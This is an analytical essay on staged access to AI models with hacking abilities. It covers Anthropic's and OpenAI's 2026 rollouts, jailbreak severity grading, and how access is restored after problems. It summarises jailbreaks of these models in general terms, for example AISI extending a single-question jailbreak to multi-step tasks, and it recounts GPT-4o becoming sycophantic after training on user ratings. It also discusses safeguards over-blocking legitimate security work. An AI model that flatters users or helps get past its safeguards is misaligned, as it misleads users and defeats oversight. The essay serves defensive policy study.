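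People have to check each report, which takes much longer than generating it. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's automated scanner, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

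Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck cites the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others are finding the same flaws first, but those don't show it, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) does acknowledge that different people and models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, before it publishes a serious flaw.

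Flaws seem to get fixed much faster when whoever finds them owns the code. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). In an early update on Glasswing, it wrote that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. These are companies' own accounts, and an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability. Still, the ledger leaves out partners' fixes to their own software, so it understates the value of early access. The head start has probably helped well-staffed companies most and volunteer projects least.

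The wider totals are harder to interpret. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had 93,450 new entries for 2026 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck, compared with Cisco Talos's count of 48,196 for all of 2025. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the 2025 entries by the end of that year. In the first half of 2026 they exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes as roughly the overall rate. More discovery has therefore not made the typical flaw much more likely to be exploited, but if that rate holds now that the total has nearly doubled, about twice as many flaws will be exploited.

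Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the head start had worked and defenders had fixed the vulnerabilities before attackers could use them.

### How long the head start lasts

A head start against misuse ends when attackers can get an equally capable model without effective safeguards, usually one with open weights. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February at hacking, but in overall ability it matched only one from December 2025.

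Broader measures give a similar range. Epoch AI, a research group, puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may look better on public benchmarks because their developers can tune them to those tests.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the release of the weights at about 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

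The lag also depends on the ability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reproduces Z.ai's results, in which GLM-5.3 was level with the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%).

Defenders cannot use all 143 days, because a patch protects people only once they install it. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported. If installation takes that long, defenders have less than two months to find flaws, check them and write fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six releases.

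The end of the head start has not led to an obvious disaster. Blanco reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used.

### When delay stops paying

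Suppose a developer has given vetted defenders a model that finds software flaws, and is deciding how many months to wait before releasing it to everyone. The figures are invented:

- Defenders fix 100 flaws a month, and users install the fixes at once.
- Each flaw fixed before attackers get such a model prevents $300,000 of damage, or $30 million for each month's fixes.
- Each month of delay costs the public $20 million in benefits forgone.
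- An equivalent open-weight model appears after five months.

If D is the delay in months, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

30 × min(D, 5) − 20 × D.

| Delay | Damage prevented | Benefits forgone | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 5 months | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 8 months | $150 million | $160 million | −$10 million |
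| 12 months | $150 million | $240 million | −$90 million |

Each month of waiting is worth $10 million up to month five. After that, attackers have the open model whatever the developer does, so each further month costs $20 million. By seven and a half months, the losses have cancelled out the earlier gains.

If defenders fix only 50 flaws a month, waiting prevents $15 million of damage a month but costs $20 million, so any delay does more harm than good. Slow patching can therefore be a reason to release sooner, although hiring more people to check and fix flaws would usually be better. The same calculation applies to Stein-Perlman's argument. If the public version's safeguards prevent 90% of the extra damage from early release, waiting prevents only $3 million of damage a month, and the developer should release at once while defenders keep their trusted access.

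The developer won't know the five-month figure in advance, so it can instead set its gate to reopen the decision when an open model reaches a stated score on the relevant hacking tests. This applies only to misuse. A rival's release is no evidence that the developer's own agent won't delete customers' files, so a delay to gather evidence about malfunction may still be worthwhile.

### Data that would settle the length of a delay

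The most useful missing number is the share of the unpatched flaws that an open model can find. Anthropic could measure this by running each new open model on the software versions in its ledger, and publish the result. If GLM-5.3 found 5% of the flaws, Anthropic would still have a reason to withhold the ability, but at 80% most of the advantage of withholding it would be gone.

Developers also need to know when users install fixes, not just when maintainers release them. Software companies could publish the share of machines running each fix 30, 60 and 90 days after its release. Investigators could record whether attackers exploited a flaw before defenders discovered it, between its discovery and the release of a fix, or after the release. Only attacks after discovery show how well defenders used their head start.

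A developer could count the new weaknesses it finds in its safeguards during each week of limited release. If testers are still finding serious ones in week eight, more time is probably worthwhile. A count near zero is a reason to widen access only if the testers are still trying hard.

The benefits lost by waiting are the hardest part to measure, because there is no record of what people without access would have done with it. A developer that admits defenders by lottery could estimate the benefit of a month of access by comparing how many flaws the early and late groups fix over the same months.

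## When and how to shrink access again

A developer that expands early to avoid the downsides of waiting will sometimes expand too far. If each expansion step has a 3% chance of admitting an unsafe use, the chance that the safe set contains at least one unsafe use after 20 steps is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). If that use causes one serious incident a week, a developer that removes it within two weeks has about two incidents, while a developer that can only expand access has about 52 a year for as long as the system runs.

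SafeOpt never has to remove a point from its safe set because it takes its assumptions as true. In a deployment, a use that was safe when it was approved can become unsafe later, for example when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. In its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic accepts that their effectiveness may change after release and plans to keep checking whether they are sufficient.

### Triggers and who may pull them

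A trigger is a result that the developer has agreed in advance will shrink the safe set. For each trigger, the developer should specify a measurement, a level and an action. "We will respond to serious concerns" specifies none of these, so staff under pressure to keep a product running can always decide that a concern isn't serious.

For common errors, the developer can calculate the level. The evidence for the hospital's prescription checker allowed an error rate of up to 1 in 10,000, and staff notice 60% of errors. At that rate they would notice 0.6 errors on average in 10,000 prescriptions. The chance of noticing three or more is

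1 − e^(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6²/2) ≈ 2%.

Three noticed errors in a batch of 10,000 suggest that the tool is worse than the hospital believed, and the hospital could agree beforehand that pharmacists will then go back to checking everything. Even if the error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, there is about an 11% chance of setting off this trigger during the five batches of the next stage. For a harm that nobody could accept even once, the trigger should be a single incident or near miss.

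Somebody also needs the authority to restrict access. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that leading AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer that assigns responsibilities and sets incident-reporting deadlines based on severity.

It makes sense to require less agreement to shrink access than to widen it. One on-call engineer could be allowed to pause a feature, while restoring it would require a meeting. A mistaken pause usually interrupts service for a few hours, whereas a mistaken expansion can hurt people. Outsiders may also have the power to shrink access, as when California's regulators took away the driverless-car company Cruise's permits in 2023.

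### Four kinds of contraction

A developer can block one ability, demote one access tier, go back to an older model or withdraw the system entirely.

| Kind | When it fits | What users fall back on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one ability | The fault or jailbreak affects one kind of request | The rest of the model, or an older model for the blocked requests | Attackers may reach the same ability another way |
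| Demote one tier | One class of users is misusing the system, or the developer can't monitor them | The abilities they had before | Careful users lose access along with careless ones |
| Revert to an older model | An update changed behaviour across many kinds of request | The previous version | Its old flaws come back |
| Withdraw the system | The harm is severe and no narrower measure would stop it | Staff, another product or nothing | Everyone loses the benefits |

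The narrowest measure that stops the harm is usually best, but a developer often has to act before it knows the cause. If the possible harm is severe, the developer should restrict access broadly and restore it as it rules out causes. If the harm is mild, it can start with a narrow restriction and widen it if the harm continues.

Developers have to prepare narrow measures before they need them. Anthropic had none that fitted the government's order in June 2026, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Reverting also requires an older version that still works, so a developer should keep one ready and practise switching to it. Once a model's weights are published, none of these measures can recall them.

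### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows that a gate can fail even when most tests pass. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened at the gate:

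- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Safety tests that could block a release concentrated mostly on harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them specifically reported sycophancy.

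OpenAI had favourable numbers, but the testers were uneasy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such ratings, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, so their unease was more independent evidence than the ratings.

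The update also combined several changes to how OpenAI's model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI handled the rollback better than the checks before release. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

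Changing the instructions was a sensible first step because it was quick and reduced much of the harm. Reverting the model was then the right way to pull back, since the fault affected its manner in all sorts of conversations and no filter could have isolated it. But in OpenAI's account, staff judged that the model fell short of expectations with no threshold set beforehand, so a slower or less visible fault might have lasted much longer.

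Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy, but the company had not made meeting that standard a condition for deployment.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

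The promise to act on impressions is the most important change and the hardest to enforce, because somebody still has to decide how much unease justifies holding a release. One workable rule would let any two expert testers hold a release until someone has built a test for their concern. This rule might have delayed the April 2025 update by a week or two.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

With jailbreaks, developers more often have too many warnings than too few. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, and a developer that withdrew its model after each one would hardly ever have it running. In June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to turn its four criteria for judging jailbreaks into a severity scale.

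Anthropic published an early version soon afterwards, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each criterion separately:

- **Capability gain** over existing tools scores highest if the jailbreak greatly speeds up experts, and lower if an expert has to sort the good answers from the bad.
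- **Breadth** scores 0 if the technique works on only a single vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponisation** assumes that the attacker already knows the technique, and scores higher the less effort and prompting skill an attack then takes.
- **Discoverability** scores 0 if a trusted researcher has kept the technique confidential.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. They can assign a higher one, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

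A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way avoids wasting effort on abilities that everyone has, but as with other marginal-risk arguments, the standard loosens as open models improve.

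The newest proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's first three criteria. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and in two other systems that provide information a severity score alone does not. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it.

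### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4, and totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to CJS-1 to CJS-4. In one invented case, a security firm spends two months developing a technique that makes a public model write exploits for one class of flaw better than any existing tool can, and tells only the developer. In the other, someone posts a single prompt online that gets the model to help with dozens of basic attacks slightly better than free tutorials do.

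| Criterion | Confidential expert technique | Public beginner's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 13 |
| Level | CJS-2 (medium) | CJS-4 (critical) |

The developer has some time to respond to the confidential technique. It can train a classifier to block that class of exploit, let vetted defenders keep their access, and ask the firm to stay quiet until the fix is ready. If the technique had already produced an exploit for an unpatched flaw in a popular browser, assessors could raise the level and the developer should act at once.

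The developer should act on the public prompt the same day. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Here the developer could block the prompt and its obvious variants and widen the safety margin until it has a better classifier, but it has no reason to withdraw the model.

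The ranking is questionable, though. The confidential technique gives skilled attackers something new, while the public prompt gives beginners roughly what they could find anyway. Because the scores are added together, a method that is well known and easy to use can rank high despite a small gain. A developer could correct for this by using gain and breadth to decide how much access to remove, and the other two criteria to decide how fast to remove it.

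Small disagreements between assessors can also change a rating greatly. If they gave the public prompt a capability gain of 0 instead of 1, it would fall from CJS-4 to CJS-0. In Anthropic's own examples, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

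Whoever assigns the scores therefore has a lot of influence, and developers have an interest in low scores. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories listen but contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. A shared scale would make these disputes easier to settle, especially if someone outside the company assigned the capability-gain score.

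### What contraction costs

The hospital's checker catches about ten dangerous interactions a month that staff would have missed, so a week's pause leaves two or three patients unprotected. Suppose an alarm suggests a fault that would cause 20 equally serious errors in that week. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 2.5/20, or 12.5%.

If the suspected fault concerns one drug that appears in a tenth of prescriptions, the hospital can pause the tool for that drug alone. This reduces the loss from pausing to 0.25 patients and the break-even chance of a fault to 1.25%. A developer with narrow controls can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence, and false alarms do less damage.

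Shrinking access also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on a system. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A sudden change in the model could upset some of them even if the new behaviour is better. Developers can reduce the disruption by giving notice when the danger allows it and by keeping an older version available. They should also act early, because an unsafe use becomes harder to withdraw the longer people rely on it.

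Staff can also be discouraged from reporting problems. An engineer who reports one may cause a shutdown that loses the company millions, and will look foolish if the alarm is false. Colleagues who see this may keep their next worry to themselves. If managers repeatedly overrule testers' warnings, the testers have little reason to keep giving them.

Automatic triggers help because nobody has to take the blame for a pause that starts when a metric crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe internal alerts has a similar effect because it makes pausing the ordinary choice. A company can also have one person report a problem and another decide how to respond, and it can accept some false alarms as normal. If a year passes without a false alarm, staff may not be reporting their concerns.

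### Criteria for restoring access

A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to restore access as soon as complaints stop. It should first meet these conditions:

1. **It can explain the failure.** Engineers can reproduce the fault, and it disappears when they remove the supposed cause. If they can't find the cause, they need a new barrier that would contain the fault if it returned.
2. **The gate would now catch it.** The developer runs its new tests on the version it withdrew, and that version fails. OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, for example, should reject the update of April 2025.
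3. **Somebody else has tested the fix.** Before Anthropic restored Fable 5, researchers at CAISI had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones.
4. **A search of old records has found no similar cases**, or the developer has dealt with those it found.
5. **The fix hasn't created a worse problem.** A classifier that stops every attack but blocks half of all legitimate work has moved the harm elsewhere.

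Access should then return in stages. The repaired system is a new version, so its earlier clean record is weaker evidence of safety. If the hospital repairs its checker and can't show that the old record still applies, it has to start counting from zero. After 3,000 prescriptions with no noticed errors, and with 60% of errors detected, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/1,800, or about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the fault. With the same budget of five errors, the next stage can cover only 3,000 prescriptions.

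Every contraction also needs a review date. Without one, a temporary block can last for years because nobody has the job of lifting it. For a jailbreak, the review can include a new score for capability gain. If free tools now provide everything the block was keeping from attackers, the block mostly inconveniences defenders, and the developer can lift it without waiting for a perfect fix.

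## How Anthropic and OpenAI widened access in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that could find flaws in widely used software and turn them into attacks. Both companies widened access to these abilities in stages. Anthropic began with organisations it chose, while OpenAI let individual security workers apply and checked who they were.

### Anthropic's steps from April to November

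Claude Fable, the public model, and Claude Mythos, the version for vetted users, differ only in their safeguards. When version 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to an older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Someone who builds websites therefore gets nearly all of the model's capability, but a security researcher soon runs into the safeguards.

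With this arrangement, Anthropic can widen access by changing the safeguards or the list of users, without changing the model. The table shows each widening and the evidence or reason Anthropic gave for it.

| Date in 2026 | What widened | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 40 organisations get Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing | Defenders need time to fix flaws before similar models spread |
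| Early June | Glasswing grows to about 200 organisations | The same reason |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing members can upgrade to Mythos 5 | Testers found no universal jailbreak |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after a suspension | A new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Fable 5 answers many more everyday biology and medical questions | A retrained classifier causes about 85% fewer fallbacks |
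| 21 August | Mythos 5 scans code for business customers | Customers receive results but cannot instruct the model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 looks for software vulnerabilities | Testers found no critical jailbreak |
| 9 November | Version 5.2 replaces 5.1, and more vetted users can apply for Mythos | Tests before release |

Reports differ on how large Project Glasswing had become by June. TechSpot reported about 150 organisations since April, while other counts are close to 200, seemingly because they include the original members. According to SC Media, 150 more organisations joined about a week before Fable 5 came out. With the 40 or so that had access in April, that makes about 190.

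Leaks are more likely when more organisations have access. Mythos Preview leaked when about 40 organisations had it. If every organisation is equally likely to cause a leak, one leak among 40 organisations suggests nearly five among 190 over the same length of time.

### The evidence for releasing Fable 5

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. It stated this condition in advance, but when it repeated the condition in June, it did not say how it would measure "reliably", so outsiders could not check whether the company had met it.

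Anthropic worked hard on the safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. The results were good in several tests:

- When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks.
- An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
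- Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and over 1,000 hours of work produced no universal one.

The last result is weaker than it looks because, by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is still consistent with about one every 330 hours. Once a model is public, 330 people can together put in that much work in an hour.

Testers' skill also matters more than the hours they spend. SC Media reports that AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5 and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the approach to multi-step tasks, which Anthropic described as progress towards a universal jailbreak. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite an earlier version of Fable's safeguards.

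Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and laborious that it could catch them before people used them at scale, but it didn't claim that it could prevent them all. A jailbreak that takes a few hours is not slow, although few attackers are as skilled as AISI's testers. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to help it catch attacks that stretch over many requests.

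Part of the staging in June was due to limited capacity rather than safety. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could serve, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for use until it had more capacity. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that each stage of a release is a safety test.

### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had used to find software vulnerabilities. The controls required Anthropic to block access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

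Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the jailbreak with Amazon and the government. According to Anthropic, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Those models remained available, so the suspension did almost nothing to stop an attacker who wanted these results.

A short suspension to test the technique could still have made sense, because on the first day nobody could rule out that it unlocked something only Fable 5 could do. But Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

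Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. This order makes sense because the controls concerned who the users were, and a short list of organisations is easier to verify than millions of subscribers.

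The new classifier's figure received the most attention, and Poireault (2026) put it at the top of his report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure applies only to the technique that Amazon's researchers described, and somebody may find a variant that works more often. People can also retry the original technique. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more here than the percentage.

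Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the government had shut down a model whose safeguards another part considered excellent. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favourable opinion, and AISI's quick success against the launch version suggests that version's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's account implies.

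Anthropic also wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. AISI's jailbreak is hard to call minor, because it drew answers to questions about exploiting vulnerabilities, which lie beyond the safety margin. Those answers may have had little practical use, but Anthropic didn't explain how it had classified them.

Anthropic did fairly well against the conditions for restoring access. It reproduced the fault, built a classifier that catches it, and had outsiders test the fix. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention searching earlier traffic for other people who had used the technique.

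The new classifier also flags more harmless requests, which security workers were already complaining about. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that legitimate requests set off Fable 5's safeguards far more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" that Anthropic had reported. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the name of the public vulnerability catalogue, were enough. But Anthropic's figure was the share of all users' sessions in which the safeguards triggered, not a false-positive rate. If 3% of users worked in security and every one of their sessions triggered a fallback, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Developers should publish this rate separately for each affected profession.

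### Opening everyday biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked. The model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful requests in this field can look like ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, so the company chose to release the model for other uses and work on biology afterwards.

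This is a sensible way to choose a starting set. People who wanted help with code didn't have to wait for a decision about viruses, and people with biology questions still got answers from an older model.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a nurse with a clinical question. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so professional biologists gained little.

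The 85% reduction in fallbacks shows that the change helped users, but it is not evidence of safety, since switching the classifier off would have reduced fallbacks by 100%. Assessing safety requires comparing how many dangerous requests the new and old classifiers miss. Anthropic said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

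### Results without the model

On 21 August Anthropic found a way to spread the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving more people the model. Claude Security, a product for business customers, began using Mythos 5 to scan their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the process:

1. The customer selects some of its own code.
2. Mythos 5 scans the code in the background.
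3. The customer gets a list of vulnerabilities, with severity ratings and suggested fixes.
4. A person reviews and approves each fix before anyone applies it.

The customer can never tell Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

Narrowing the output in this way is a stronger barrier than asking a model to refuse, because users can't get around it by arguing with the model. But a list of vulnerabilities is also useful to an attacker, and anyone can copy an open-source program into their own project and scan it. The protection therefore depends on how well Anthropic knows its customers and whether it notices when a customer scans software they don't maintain.

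### Finding flaws without exploiting them

Anthropic opened part of this ability to everyone on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could now look for software vulnerabilities but still could not develop exploits. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) continued to go to an older model, as did requests to find flaws in programs without access to their source code.

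The government acted in June because a jailbreak made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities. In September, less than three months later, anyone could ask the model to do so. Anthropic had classed this activity as ambiguous and blocked it, so the September change moved the boundary of permitted use past the safety margin.

A good argument for the change was that blocking the search for flaws no longer kept much from attackers, while blocking exploits still did. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 only about four days earlier, and by Z.ai's own figures that model was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at building exploits. Anthropic gave a different reason, that finding flaws is defensive work that makes software safer, which is true but was equally true in June.

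Before the release, two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The standard is lenient, because a jailbreak can be serious without being critical.

Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Some of this reduction came from allowing a new activity, not from making fewer mistakes. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 requests, 40 of which asked the model to find vulnerabilities. Allowing all such requests removes 40 blocks, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

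Anthropic also relaxed its monitoring in the same release. It was developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores a business customer's data on the customer's own servers and screens it there automatically. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Classifiers can still screen each request without stored data. But Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention to catch attacks spread over many requests, and it can't run an improved detector over records it never kept. It would have been safer to keep the retention rule until the replacement was ready.

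Solaiman and colleagues' distinction between availability and accessibility implies that price also affects how widely people use a model. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic cut the cost of some agent work by up to 45%, and in November it lowered the basic price by a fifth. Each cut probably increased exposure, but no safety gate applied to either.

### The two verification programmes

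Vetted users can have some of Fable's restrictions lifted through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for biologists and medical researchers. Each lifts only the safeguards that block the user's professional work. A biologist who gets Mythos for drug research still can't use it to write exploits. This limits the harm if somebody steals the account or lies on the application.

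The cybersecurity programme first gave approved organisations weaker models, Opus and Sonnet, with fewer restrictions. In August Anthropic announced that Mythos would follow, and by November security teams could apply for advanced abilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This order lets Anthropic see how a team behaves with a less dangerous model before offering that team a more dangerous one. That would be useful evidence about misuse if Anthropic checked each team's record before giving it access to the more dangerous model, but the company's announcements don't mention such a check.

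Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to US organisations. When version 5.2 arrived in November, Anthropic described both programmes as "recently expanded".

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic and planned to admit more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber, with strict identity checks, in February. Parameter reported that the programme had several hundred testers by April and that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified security workers within weeks. Participants could use a model trained to refuse defensive work less often.

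By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The public had GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, verified defenders had the same model through Trusted Access for Cyber, and specialists could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber that month. OpenAI also let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their services. According to ITPro, these companies' customers benefited from the model, but only the companies could use it directly.

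OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a limited preview before general release. In August, it reorganised the upper levels under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each version completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Level in August | Model | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
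|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that screens requests | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Testing exploits, simulating attacks | 95.0% |

Blue and the public version have almost the same score because GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse these requests. Removing the screening system helps with ordinary defensive work that the system used to block by mistake, but it does little for advanced work.

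The single step from Blue to Red raises the share of advanced requests that the model completes from 2% to 95%. In SafeOpt's terms, the safety score could change steeply between the two, so a clean record among Blue users is weak evidence about what would happen if they moved to Red. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model, completed 57.3% of these requests. OpenAI raised the figure because security researchers had complained about refusals.

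Both tiers guard against misuse by requiring people to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and legally attest to how they will use the model. From September, OpenAI also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet.

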